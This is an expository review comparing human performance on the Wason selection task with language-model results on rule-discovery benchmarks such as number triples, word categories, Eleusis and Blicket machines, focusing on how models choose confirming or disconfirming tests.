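Information gain predicts the two most popular cards in all four rows, but this overstates how well it fits people's choices. On the model's own assumptions, the rule "if not A, then 3" is nearly impossible, since far more cards have a letter other than A than have a 3, so Oaksford and Chater have to add that people adjust the probability of "not A" downwards. Stahl and colleagues also found that the model poorly fitted the combinations of cards people chose. When they printed "a number which is not 3" on a card instead of "4", matching fell by about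 a third, although the wording of a card shouldn't change how rare anything is.

The model that did fit their data includes an idea from Evans and Over that people sometimes test the opposite of a rule containing "not". Given "if A, then not 3", they test "if A, then 3" and pick the A and the 3. If that is right, some apparent matching is a positive test strategy applied to the opposite hypothesis. Psychologists haven't settled the matter, and *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2018) summarises 16 theories of the task.

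### Rules about what people must do

People do far better when the rule is *deontic* (it says what someone must or may do) than when it is *descriptive* (it claims that something is the case). Another of Kirby's experiments used the rule "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 21". Of the participants, 91% checked the beer drinker, 86% the 19-year-old, and only 7% the 22-year-old.

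Enforcing a drinking-age rule differs from testing a hypothesis, because a 19-year-old with a beer breaks the rule without making it false. The checker only has to catch offenders. Oaksford and Chater therefore model these choices using the benefits and harms of checking each card, instead of the information it provides. Kirby's results fit this approach. When he warned people that they could lose their job for checking an innocent customer, the share who checked a 4-year-old fell from 71% to 39%, while the share who checked the 19-year-old barely changed.

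The improvement seems to come from looking for violators rather than from a better grasp of "if", and rules that give permission are even better evidence of this. Under the rule "if a passenger has had a cholera vaccination, then they may enter the country", an immigration officer should check unvaccinated passengers and people who are entering. Several studies found that people in the officer's role pick these cards, which are not-P and Q, the reverse of the logical choice. Cosmides (1989) also asked people to find out whether a deontic rule was in force at all, and their choices returned to roughly the usual pattern.

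### Language models on descriptive and deontic rules

Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 160 selection problems, half descriptive and half deontic. The deontic half covers obligations and prohibitions. Each half has 20 problems for each of the four patterns of negation in the table above. They tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, and counted an answer as correct only if it contained both right cards and no others. These are the accuracies without worked examples in the prompt:

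| Model | Deontic | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B (reasoning) | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss 120B (reasoning) | 100% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B (reasoning) | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B (reasoning) | 98.8% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2% | 21.2% |

Every model did better on deontic rules, even when the prompt included worked examples or asked a non-reasoning model to think step by step. Step-by-step thinking widened the gap for Llama 3.3, to 83.8% on deontic rules against 45.0% on the others.

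The errors mostly look like matching, most clearly in Gemma 3 27B. On descriptive rules, it chose the item mentioned in the second half of the rule 70% of the time when that item fitted the rule and 80% of the time when it could refute the rule. When the rule said "not Q", a model with confirmation bias should have favoured the card that fitted "not Q", but Gemma chose that card only 2.5% of the time. On deontic rules, gpt-oss 20B chose the supporting card in 45% of "if P, then Q" problems and 5% of "if P, then not Q" problems.

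The other reasoning models made almost no errors on deontic rules, and their errors on descriptive rules don't seem to fit either bias. On plain "if P, then Q" problems, gpt-oss 120B never made the classic human mistake of picking the Q card, and it picked the not-Q card 95% of the time. Its main error was adding the not-P card, which it did in 40% of these problems.

Some of these extra choices may be defensible. One rule was that if a card shows no musical note, there is no word for a feeling on its other side. The cards showed a musical note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast". The official answer is the percent sign and "Sad", but both gpt-oss models also turned "Fast". Read literally, the rule applies to that card too, because it shows no musical note, and a feeling word on its back would break the rule. The sample prompt in the paper leaves this possible because it doesn't specify that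 each card has a symbol on one side and a word on the other. According to Oaksford and Chater, a similar ambiguity had affected experiments on people, and matching disappeared when the experimenters removed it.

The scores on descriptive rules therefore probably understate what the reasoning models can do. Part of their advantage on deontic rules may also come from clearer cards, since "Sunny" and "Guard leaving" leave less doubt about what could be on the back.

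*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) tested commercial models on one deontic problem, in which passengers must show a passport to fly abroad. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right in all 169 runs across English, Hebrew and Russian. GPT-4o was right in 49 of 58 runs in English but only 24 of 53 in Russian, so its success depended on more than the logic of the problem. Of the 58 people who took the English version, 11 were right. All these models are older than the ones in use in December 2026, and several already score near 100% on deontic rules, so the task is of little use for distinguishing newer models.

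### One choice without feedback

A high score on the selection task shows that a model can recognise which evidence would refute a given rule. An agent doing research also has to think of the rule and design its own tests, as in rule-discovery games played over many turns. Nobody turns the cards over in the selection task, so a model never has to read a result that contradicts its hypothesis or give up the hypothesis because of it.

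In an older variant of the task, Johnson-Laird and Wason (1970) gave people the claim "all the triangles are black" and two boxes, one with 15 black shapes and the other with 15 white shapes. People could ask for shapes one at a time and see each before choosing the next. Nearly all started with black shapes, which could not refute the claim, but everyone went on to check all 15 white shapes. Oaksford and Chater attribute this to the equal numbers of black and white shapes, which make "black" a common property. Learning from each answer may also have helped.

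In the other variant, Wason (1969) tried to talk people out of their first choice on the four cards. He got them to agree that a P card with not-Q on its back would break the rule, and eventually he turned over the not-Q card and showed them a P. Even after seeing this evidence, only 42% chose the two cards that could reveal it by the last attempt.

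## Which tests models choose in rule-discovery games

The first language models tested on rule-discovery games did badly. In *WILT*, Banatt, Cheng and colleagues (2024) let 20 models test up to 30 number triples before making a single guess at a hidden rule. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14 of 50 rules (28%). Models often settled on a plausible rule and kept proposing triples that fitted it, and weaker ones repeated tests they had already run. In December 2024, eleven models did worse on rules about lists of integers, finding 11% of them on average even though their prompt told them to avoid confirmation bias.

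Both trials mainly measured how often models found the rule. Two benchmarks from 2026 also counted positive and negative tests, and their results appear at first to conflict.

### Rules about number triples

Jhaveri and colleagues tested models on 16 hidden rules, in four groups of four. Each group has five starting triples, and each triple fits all four rules in its group. For example, 97-67-37 fits "all prime", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". A model plays a separate game for each rule from each starting triple, which makes 80 games of up to 45 tests each. The results below come from the plain prompt, which explains the game without advising which tests to choose. The last column converts the I:C ratio to a share of all tests.

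| Model | Games solved (of 80) | Solved before any test | I:C ratio | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 1 | 0.35 | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18 | 14 | 0.72 | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26 | 18 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 4 | 0.37 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 9 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 17 | 7 | 0.15 | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 27 | 10 | 0.19 | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 33 | 12 | 0.14 | 12% |
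| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, thinking | 28 | 6 | 0.32 | 24% |
| QwQ-32B, thinking | 40 | 9 | 0.36 | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 58 | 7 | 0.66 | 40% |

Jhaveri and colleagues count these as eleven models, although three of them appear twice. Success ranges from 6% to 73%, and every model ran more positive tests than negative ones. In the extreme case, GPT-4o named the right rule in nine games, each time before running a test, and ran 45 tests in the other 71 games without finding the rule.

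Even these success rates reflect lenient scoring. A model succeeded if it stated the right rule in any round, even if it dropped that rule in the next. It was never told whether the rules it guessed were right. Wason set a much stricter standard by asking people to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

The labels seem reliable, since one of the researchers checked 200 by hand and agreed with 197. It is less certain whether the stated guess is what the model believes. When Jhaveri and colleagues re-ran Qwen3-8B from the same points in its games, the new guess matched the original about 82% of the time.

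### Thinking mode: more success, fewer negative tests

Thinking mode made Qwen3 better at the game, even though a smaller share of its tests were negative. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, while its I:C ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, which means negative tests fell from a third of the total to an eighth. The two smaller Qwen3 models changed in the same direction. The gain in success is larger if we leave out the games that the model solved with its first guess. Of the remaining rules, Qwen3-32B found 21 of 68 with thinking mode on and 8 of 62 with it off.

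One likely explanation is that thinking lets a model learn more from each answer. Qwen3-32B wrote about 7 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn without thinking, just enough for a short guess or a triple, and about 1,030 with it. A model that writes 7 tokens has no room to check whether its triple fits its own guess, so some of its negative tests may be accidental. The I:C ratio counts these the same as deliberate attempts at refutation, because it depends only on whether the triple fits the guess.

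Positive tests can also refute many of the wrong guesses in these games. For example, a model that starts from 97-67-37 might guess "decreasing" when the rule is "all prime". The triple 9-6-3 is then a positive test, and the answer "no" refutes the guess. But if the model guesses "decreasing primes" and the rule is "all positive", every positive test gets a "yes", so none can refute the guess.

Success rates by type of rule are consistent with this. QwQ-32B solved 76% of games about number properties, such as "all prime" or "all end with 1", but only 7% of games about signs, such as "all positive". Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 92% and 40%, respectively. About one triple in eight is all positive, while only one in a thousand has three numbers ending in 1, so a guess is much more likely to be too narrow when the rule is about signs. But the evidence is weak, because some number-property rules are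 also broad, and a rule like "all end with 1" is easier to spot in the starting triple.

Jhaveri and colleagues report that models with higher I:C ratios solve more games, both with and without thinking mode, but their analysis includes runs with prompts designed to change how models test. Across the table's eleven rows, the rank correlation between the I:C ratio and success is only about 0.1. It is about 0.66 for the six thinking models, but six points are too few to support a firm conclusion.

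The ratio also gives more weight to failed games, because it counts all 45 tests in a failed game but only those up to the first correct guess in a solved one. About 86% of the tests behind Qwen3-32B's thinking-mode ratio come from games it failed. A low ratio may therefore partly result from failure, since a model that gets stuck on one idea has many more turns to repeat the same kind of test. This doesn't fully explain the effect of thinking mode, because the share of negative tests also fell in solved games, from 35% to 19%.

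A further experiment suggests that these models can choose negative tests when they have alternative rules to consider. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models, in thinking mode, a list of 12 candidate rules and told them that all were equally likely. The games allowed only four tests. The share of negative tests, which had been between 12% and 16% in the main games, rose to 36% for Qwen3-8B, 47% for Qwen3-14B and 50% for Qwen3-32B. Part of the rise may come from the shorter games, since the models had no time to get stuck. But a rise would also be expected if the models test one-sidedly partly because they consider only one rule.

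### Word categories that start too narrow

Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with words. The player sees three items and has to name the hidden category they belong to. The items always come from a narrower category inside it, so the player's first hypothesis is usually too narrow, and only a negative test can refute it. Each of 12 models played 100 games of up to 20 turns. On each turn, the player either tests three new items, which get a "yes" only if all three belong, or guesses the category and learns whether the guess is right.

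In one game, GPT-5.2-Chat saw "thermoreceptor", "lateral line" and "third eye". It first tested other unusual sense organs and got a "yes". On turn 4 it guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors", which was wrong. On turn 6 it tested "heart", "kidney" and "lung", which are not sense organs, and got another "yes". It then guessed "anatomical body parts" and won.

GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games, 75%, and only 27.3% of its tests were positive. The reasoning model gpt-oss 120B came second with 68%. Instruction-tuned models, which answer without writing out long reasoning first, won at most 41% of their games, and between 66% and 82% of their tests were positive. The small reasoning models GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B won only 12% and 21%, so reasoning alone was not enough. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the share of positive tests and success was −0.779.

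To look at single games, Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to all 1,200 of them. It estimates the chance of winning from the share of positive tests, while allowing for differences between models and for errors in the answers the player received. For an average model with no detected errors in its answers, the fitted formula is

log-odds of winning = 1.955 − 4.148 × share of positive tests.

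This gives an 88% chance of winning a game with only negative tests, 47% with equal numbers of negative and positive tests, and 10% with only positive tests.

The adjustment for wrong answers matters because each model also played the *oracle*, which judges whether items belong to the category. A model with a poor grasp of categories could therefore have given itself wrong answers. Most oracles agreed with a human annotator between 85% and 95% of the time, and their errors had no clear effect on which models won.

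GPT-5.2-Chat ran about 20% positive tests in games it won and 50% in games it lost, but the regression doesn't show that positive tests cause losses. A model that has run out of good ideas may try a wild one and first check whether it works at all, so being stuck may lead to positive tests as well as result from them.

To check the assumption behind the design, Bertolazzi and colleagues also had GPT-5-Mini compare the model's hypothesis (H) with the true rule (R) at every test turn. H was too narrow on more than half of the turns for nearly every model except GPT-5.2-Chat, which had more cases of partial overlap. They could then calculate how often a test refuted the hypothesis. The rate was 59.2% for gpt-oss 20B, 53.4% for gpt-oss 120B and 49.5% for GPT-5.2-Chat, compared with 18.0% for Llama 4 Maverick. This rate had a correlation of −0.937 with the share of positive tests, so in these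 games it was negative tests that exposed wrong hypotheses. The refutation rate alone did not determine success, since gpt-oss 20B had the highest rate but won fewer games than GPT-5.2-Chat.

### Losing with mostly negative tests

In another game, GPT-5.2-Chat was given "relay", "primary coil" and "solenoid", and the answer was "artifact", meaning anything people have made. Its early negative tests showed that the items didn't need coils, and then that they didn't need to be electrical. After wrongly guessing "tangible physical objects", it tried the hypothesis that every word had two syllables. By turn 11 it was close again with "man-made components of engineered systems", but its next hypothesis was that the words contain the letter "o". Turn 14 showed that "desk", "sofa" and "lamp" also belonged, which should have led it to "man-made things". Instead, it tried "non-living things", then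 words of one syllable, and ran out of turns.

Nine of the model's 14 tests in this game were negative, so a shortage of negative tests does not explain the loss well. The tests repeatedly contradicted the model's hypotheses, but it replaced them with ones that were no better. Bertolazzi and colleagues found two signs of this pattern in failed games generally.

The first was drift, meaning that hypotheses in failed games more often overlapped only partly with the answer instead of falling entirely within it. The share of turns with partial overlap was 27 percentage points higher in failed games than in successful ones for GPT-5.2-Chat, and 22 points higher for gpt-oss 120B. In a successful game, a model usually moves from a narrow category to a broader one, such as from "bird" to "vertebrate" to "animal". A model that drifts to "carnivore" has to correct two errors at once, because some carnivores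 are not animals and many animals are not carnivores.

The other sign was a hypothesis about spelling or sound instead of meaning. At least one appeared in 23 of the 25 games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost and in 41 of the 42 that GLM-5 lost. These counts probably make such hypotheses look more harmful than they were. A lost game uses all 20 turns, while GPT-5.2-Chat won its games in 5.6 turns on average, so a model has many more chances to propose one in a lost game. Models also seem likely to turn to spelling after their better ideas have failed. The weaker models GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B showed no significant difference between won and lost games.

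### Why the two sets of results seem to disagree

Jhaveri and colleagues found that thinking models run mostly positive tests, while the best reasoning models in the category games ran mostly negative ones. The results differ less when both are expressed as the share of negative tests, as in the table.

| | Number triples (Jhaveri and colleagues) | Word categories (Bertolazzi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
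| Models without written reasoning | 20% to 42% | 18% to 34% |
| Reasoning models | 12% to 40% | 61% for GPT-5-Mini, 73% for GPT-5.2-Chat, 76% for gpt-oss 20B |

The models without written reasoning behaved much alike in the two games. Only the reasoning models differ, and there are several possible reasons.

The most obvious difference is that the two sets of results have no models in common. The three models in the bottom right cell come from OpenAI, while most of the thinking models in the number game are open-weight models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the number game, also had the highest share of negative tests among the thinking models there, so newer or larger reasoning models may choose better tests.

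The games also differ. In the category game, a player who suspects "vertebrate" can easily think of the next broader category and test an insect, while a player in the number game who suspects "decreasing primes" has no obvious broader category to try. Players in the category game also find out when a guess is wrong, which can push them to test outside their hypothesis, as happened in the sense-organ game. In the number game, a model learns that its guess is wrong only if one of its own tests shows it. This difference in feedback may be the most important one for unsupervised research, where nobody checks the agent's guesses either.

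The prompts also ask for different things. In the category game, the model writes its hypothesis, test and reasons in one reply. In the number game, it states a guess in one turn and a test in the next, each on a single line. The software deletes any thinking before the following turn, so the model can see its earlier guesses and tests but not why it made them.

The two groups of researchers count positive tests differently. Bertolazzi and colleagues label a test by what the player was trying to do. The same model that plays the game assigns the label in a separate call, based on the player's stated hypothesis and reasons. In the "artifact" game, which the player lost, the final test was "oxygen", "gold" and "water", and the hypothesis was that every word contains an "e". The test counts as positive because the player expected a "yes", even though "gold" has no "e". The Python check in the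 number game would have classified it as negative.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also compute the share of negative tests for each game and then average across games, so a quick win counts as much as a long loss. Jhaveri and colleagues pool all tests, which gives long losses more weight. If GPT-5.2-Chat ran about 4 tests in a typical win and 15 in a typical loss, pooling would lower its share of negative tests from 73% to roughly 63%. That is still well above the share for any model in the number game, so the method of counting explains only part of the gap. Separating the other causes would require running the same models on both games.

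### When models commit to a rule

An agent also has to decide when it has tested enough. Louapre (2026) studied this in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* using Eleusis, a card game in which a secret rule determines which cards a player can add to a line. On each turn, the model plays a card, learns whether the rule accepts it, states the rule it thinks most likely, and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It can also make a formal guess. A correct guess scores 31 points minus the number of turns used, and each wrong guess deducts 2 points. Each model played three rounds with each of 26 rules, with up to 30 turns per round.

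The scoring sets a clear threshold for guessing. Let p be the chance that the model's current rule is right. If it is right, guessing now saves the point that another turn would cost. If it is wrong, the guess costs 2 points. The expected gain is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2,

which is positive when p is above two thirds.

All 12 entries (one model appears at two reasoning settings) were overconfident. When they reported a confidence of 8 out of 10, their current rule was often right only about 20% of the time. At that accuracy, a guess loses 1.4 points on average. Most models partly made up for this by waiting to guess until they reported a confidence of 8 or 9.

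The size of this gap calls for some caution because Louapre checks every turn on which a model reports at least 50% confidence. A model usually guesses soon after it finds the right rule, which ends the round, but it can stay confident in a wrong rule for many turns, each of which counts as another error. Hard rules therefore supply a large share of the data. Checking every turn also improves the results of a model that waits after finding the right rule, because each turn of waiting counts as a confident and correct answer.

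GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting had the best calibration and eventually solved 95% of its rounds, with only 0.28 wrong guesses per round. But it waited an average of 3.5 turns after it first had the right rule before guessing, and it scored about 15 points to Claude Opus 4.5's 17.0. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 guessed too early and made many wrong guesses. GPT-5.2's extra turns might be worthwhile in an experiment where a false conclusion has serious consequences, so which model has the better stopping rule depends on how much worse a wrong guess is than an extra turn.

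Louapre did not analyse whether models playing Eleusis chose cards to confirm their rule, so the game can't show whether positive tests cause overconfidence. They might, since a model that has seen only passes may not account for what it never tried. Models averaged 25 points when the rule was "only spades" and 20 when it was "no spades", which fits the pattern in the other games. The second rule is just as simple but accepts three times as many cards, so an early guess such as "only hearts" can easily be too narrow.

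### Games that reward negative tests

A fair objection is that Bertolazzi and colleagues built their games so that negative tests would work best. A program that ran only negative tests, regardless of the results, would score very well on their measure, although it could never refute a hypothesis that is too broad. GPT-5.2-Chat's 73% is therefore not enough to show that it chose its tests well, because it may just have a habit that suits this game.

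A player in these games can use its results to work out which kind of test it needs. Suppose its hypothesis is wrong and equally likely to be too broad or too narrow, and that a positive test would refute a hypothesis that is too broad half the time but never one that is too narrow. After three positive tests that get a "yes", the odds are 8 to 1 that the hypothesis is too narrow. Another positive test then has only a 1/9 × 1/2 = 5.6% chance of refuting it. A model that keeps running positive tests after many "yes" results is failing to use the evidence about where its mistake could be. This is a better criticism of Llama 4 Maverick than the fact that 82% of its tests were positive.

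The number games are less one-sided, since their rules range from very narrow to very broad. But Jhaveri and colleagues did not record whether each guess was too narrow or too broad, so we can't tell from their data whether a model switched to negative tests when it needed them. A benchmark that mixed both kinds of game and recorded this could measure the switch directly. A good player should use a larger share of negative tests when its hypotheses are too narrow than when they are too broad, while a player with a fixed habit would use the same share in both cases.

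### Models may know the puzzle

Wason's puzzle appears in many textbooks and web pages, and Jhaveri and colleagues' prompt keeps much of the original wording. A model might have learned from these sources to test cases that don't fit its guess, which would make it look less biased than it would in real research. It might also imitate the people described in them, who mostly ran positive tests, and look more biased. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose word categories partly to avoid this problem.

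In other psychology experiments, recognizing the experiment can greatly change a model's behavior. In Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, people judged the length of lines after hearing a group of actors give the same wrong answer. When gpt-oss 120B was given a text version as a routine task, it never followed the group. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, it followed the group in 83% of trials. With made-up strings of symbols instead of lines, naming the experiment still produced 39%. Two Llama models stayed at or near zero under all these conditions. In a test of how strongly gpt-oss 120B's estimates followed an arbitrary number in the prompt, naming the experiment made little difference, so recognition doesn't affect every bias in the same way.

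Those experiments didn't include a rule-discovery game, so they don't show whether recognizing the task leads a model to choose more or fewer negative tests. The same design would work here, with an experimenter running the number game with and without Wason's name in the prompt, and again with an unfamiliar story in place of the triples. If the share of negative tests changed with the name, the published ratios would partly measure what a model knows about psychology.

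It is easier to rule out that a model already knows the answer than that it recognises the type of puzzle. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026), a benchmark set in an invented world, includes a check in which GPT-5.6 Sol receives everything a player knows before its first observation and has to answer at once. It scored 0 out of 120 in every version of the task. The number game has a similar built-in check, because one starting triple leads to four different answers and a model can't have memorised which of them applies. GPT-4o's nine correct first guesses show about how many it would get right by guessing alone.

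Some evidence suggests that the main pattern isn't caused by models recognizing Wason's puzzle. Models without written reasoning ran mostly positive tests both in the game that closely follows the puzzle and in the one that hardly resembles it on the surface. This is less clear for reasoning models, because their results differ between the games and recognition may be one reason.

### Models from late 2026

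Newer models still struggle to discover the rules of games that they can play almost perfectly once they are told the rules. *Witness* (2026) tests models on interactive puzzles with unstated rules and scores them out of 100, taking into account how efficiently people solve the puzzles. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.9 and GPT-6 Astra 63.7. When the prompt included the rules, they scored 97.8 and 98.6. Adding the same amount of general text instead raised their scores by only about 4 and 5 points.

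*DiG-bench* (2026) also consists of games with hidden rules, and it doesn't penalise extra experiments within the step limit. Of the eight models that played all the games, Claude Opus 5 did best. Running it in a more elaborate scaffold, Prime Agent, didn't improve its results on the two tiers where this was tried, although Prime Agent had recently scored 95.5% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, another test with unstated rules.

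These scores don't show whether the models ran too many positive tests, ran poor negative ones, or misread the results. A model can also win despite poor testing. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), which studied a version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on ARC-AGI-3, points out that a model can complete a level while several explanations of how the level works remain possible. The paper's subtitle describes a model that "States the Rules but Skips the Test".

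The chemistry benchmark in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the quality of models' tests. Models choose experiments to identify a kinetic mechanism, the series of steps by which a reaction proceeds. The benchmark compares them with two standard methods, one that spreads experiments evenly over the possible conditions and one that uses a statistical model to choose the next one. After five rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 identified the mechanism more often than either method. GPT-5.4 did about as well as the even spread, the better of the two methods.

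Qwen3-32B did worse than both methods. An agent built on it would have learned more if a simple formula had chosen its experiments, even though the model had information about the candidate mechanisms and how well each fitted the results so far.

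## How the first hypothesis limits later tests

The chemistry benchmark gave models information about the candidate mechanisms. An agent doing research usually has to come up with the candidates itself, and it can only design tests to distinguish between hypotheses it has thought of. If those hypotheses all share a familiar assumption, the agent can run many tests, read every result correctly and still never question the assumption.

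GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded a clear example in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*. They adapted the Blicket task, which psychologists use to study how children learn about causes. A machine lights up when certain objects, called Blickets, are on it, and the player has to find out which objects these are. One Blicket is enough to turn on the light under an "any" rule, while an "all" rule requires every Blicket to be on the machine at once.

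In one game, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned from a record in which objects 1 to 7 were added to the machine one by one. The light stayed off until object 7 was added, went off when 7 was removed, and came on again when 7 was put back. The model concluded that 7 was the only Blicket, but turning on the light required both 5 and 7.

Nothing in the record contradicted this conclusion. If the model considers only "any" rules, the early "off" results rule out objects 1 to 6, and "object 7" is the only answer left (leaving aside an eighth object, numbered 0). Further tests then have an expected information gain of zero, so stopping seems sensible. But the light might also need object 7 together with some of the other six, which adds 2⁶ − 1 = 63 "all" rules. If all 64 rules are equally likely, removing object 5 while leaving 7 in place has an expected gain of one bit, because half of the rules include object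 5. This test would have turned off the light and refuted the model's answer.

### How models explored the machine

In GX-Chen and colleagues' version, the player moves one object at a time and sees whether the light is on after each move. It can stop at any time, up to a limit of 32 moves, and must then say whether each object is a Blicket. The harder games have eight objects, two of which are Blickets. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of Blickets and two possible rules, which makes 512 hypotheses.

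For comparison, one program always made the move with the highest expected information gain over all of these hypotheses, and another moved at random. The table shows the average number of hypotheses left at the end of a game, calculated from the published progress scores.

| Player | Left under "any" rules | Left under "all" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Information-gain program | 1 | 1 |
| Random moves | 30 | 64 |
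| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97 | 104 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 65 |

Every model left more hypotheses open under "all" rules than under "any" rules. The random player did too, so the game itself explains part of the difference, but GPT-4o's advantage over the random player was also much smaller under "all" rules. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the random player always used all 32 moves, while GPT-4o stopped after about 19 in the games whose lengths GX-Chen and colleagues report. "All" rules are not harder for a player that considers them from the start. The information-gain program, which does so, needed an average of 12.7 moves under "all" rules and 14.6 under "any" rules.

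o3-mini and o4-mini eliminated hypotheses more slowly under "all" rules when they used more reasoning effort. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify a preference the model already has, though they did not test this.

Another test gave the models records of games that the information-gain program had played, to check whether poor exploration was the whole problem. These records leave only one possible answer. All the models improved under "all" rules, so their own exploration had lowered their scores. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse on "all" rules than on "any" rules. At least some of the errors came from misreading results. In one game where the light needed objects 2 and 5 together, GPT-4o wrote that object 2 had turned it on alone, which had never happened.

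### Children, adults and newer models

GX-Chen and colleagues also gave models a text version of an earlier experiment on people. The player first sees the machine follow an "any" rule or an "all" rule, or sees evidence that fits both. Three new objects then appear. A alone and B alone leave the light off, and A and C together turn it on. Nobody tries C alone, so either C is the only Blicket, or the light needs both A and C. Four-year-olds who had seen the machine follow an "all" rule tended to apply it to the new objects and call A a Blicket. Adults and most of the models leaned towards an "any" rule despite what they had seen. The models may have learned this preference from text that adults wrote, but the experiment can't show where it came from.

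Adults do better when they can choose their own tests. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, ran a four-object version with 306 adults. Under "all" rules, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the right objects, against 45% of those who watched someone else's. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead, and only 12% succeeded. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning a test helps only if people see its outcome, although the mismatched results may also have confused the third group.

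They ran the same task on six models, with 24 games for each kind of rule. The table shows how often players got both the objects and the rule right.

| Player | "Any" rules | "All" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
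| DeepSeek's chat model | 46% | 4% |

The preference for "any" rules therefore varies between language models. GPT-5 showed almost none of it in this small version of the task, and stronger models have come out since.

### Adding rival hypotheses to the list

GX-Chen and colleagues describe the preference as a skewed *prior*, meaning that the model gives some hypotheses too much probability before it sees any evidence. Their remedy replaces this prior with an explicit list:

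1. The model writes several different hypotheses as short Python functions, each of which predicts the light from the objects on the machine.
2. Software runs each function on all past observations and removes any that gets one wrong.
3. The model sees the remaining hypotheses and chooses a move to disprove them. If none remain, it writes new ones.

The method treats every hypothesis on the list as equally likely, however familiar it is. In the eight-object games, a longer starting list led to better exploration and better answers, and the gap between "any" and "all" rules disappeared.

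However, the instructions for writing hypotheses also mention that the machine may need either one Blicket or all of them, while the ordinary instructions refer only to "some hidden rule". Some of the improvement may therefore come from telling the model about "all" rules, a hint that nobody can give an agent investigating something new. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) named both kinds of rule in its prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every ordinary game without any list. That model is newer than GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show how much the hint helped GPT-4o.

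Thinking of the right kind of hypothesis isn't always enough either. In another of Alderete and colleagues' games, the right pair of objects turned on the machine only 70% of the time, and the prompt didn't mention chance. Claude solved 77% of these games. The researchers then added a scaffold with a monitor that could suggest that the machine was unreliable. It did so in 77% of the games, but the success rate did not improve (it was 73%), because the agent had no good method for telling a Blicket that had failed to work from an object that never works.

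A longer list can also contain many poor hypotheses, as happened when models drifted between categories in Bertolazzi and colleagues' word games. Training is another option. Models that Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned to test differently also did better on the Blicket task.

### Physical laws that are slightly wrong

In physics, a language model's training often supplies the textbook answer before the model receives any data. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) presents a benchmark called Synthetic Universes that tests what happens when that answer is slightly wrong. It pairs familiar laws with close variants. In one pair, gravity weakens with distance r as 1/r^2 in the familiar world and as 1/r^2.3 in the variant. An agent based on Claude Code receives a table of observations with neutral variable names, analyses it in Python and reports a law. The agent can't request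 more data, so the benchmark tests which hypothesis it settles on, not which experiments it chooses.

Chauhan grades each law in two ways. One program checks whether the law predicts data that the agent hasn't seen, both later in the same run and from a new starting point. Another checks whether it has the same form as the true law. Of 20 trials with variant laws, two passed both tests, six predicted well with the wrong law, three found the right law but predicted badly, and seven failed both tests. The software could not parse the other two answers.

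The drag trials show how an agent can keep a familiar law even when its own analysis points to a different one. Drag is the resistance that slows an object moving through a fluid. It is proportional to speed in the familiar world and to speed to the power 1.6 in the variant. One agent left the exponent free in its analysis and got about 1.54, but reported the familiar linear law because that law was simpler. The linear law passed the prediction test, as did the laws in the other four drag trials, although only one of the five agents recovered the true exponent. Different drag laws can predict similar paths because they all slow the object.

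The wrong gravity law is much easier to notice. A planet retraces the same ellipse under an inverse-square law, but under the variant its closest point to the centre moves round by about 70 degrees on every orbit if the orbit is nearly circular. One agent used this precession to reject the inverse-square law and estimated the exponent at 2.30. Agents recovered the law in four of the five gravity trials, but in only one of those did they also pass the prediction test, perhaps because small errors in the other numbers build up over many orbits.

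These results come from an unfinished study of a single agent. Chauhan had graded 22 of the 60 planned trials, and only two of the 22 used familiar laws. The agent succeeded in both, but two trials are too few to show whether it does worse when a law is unfamiliar. Chauhan had also not finished checking whether each table contained enough information to tell the variant from the familiar law. All five trials with a variant spring law failed both tests, and without that check we can't tell whether the agent or the data caused the failures.

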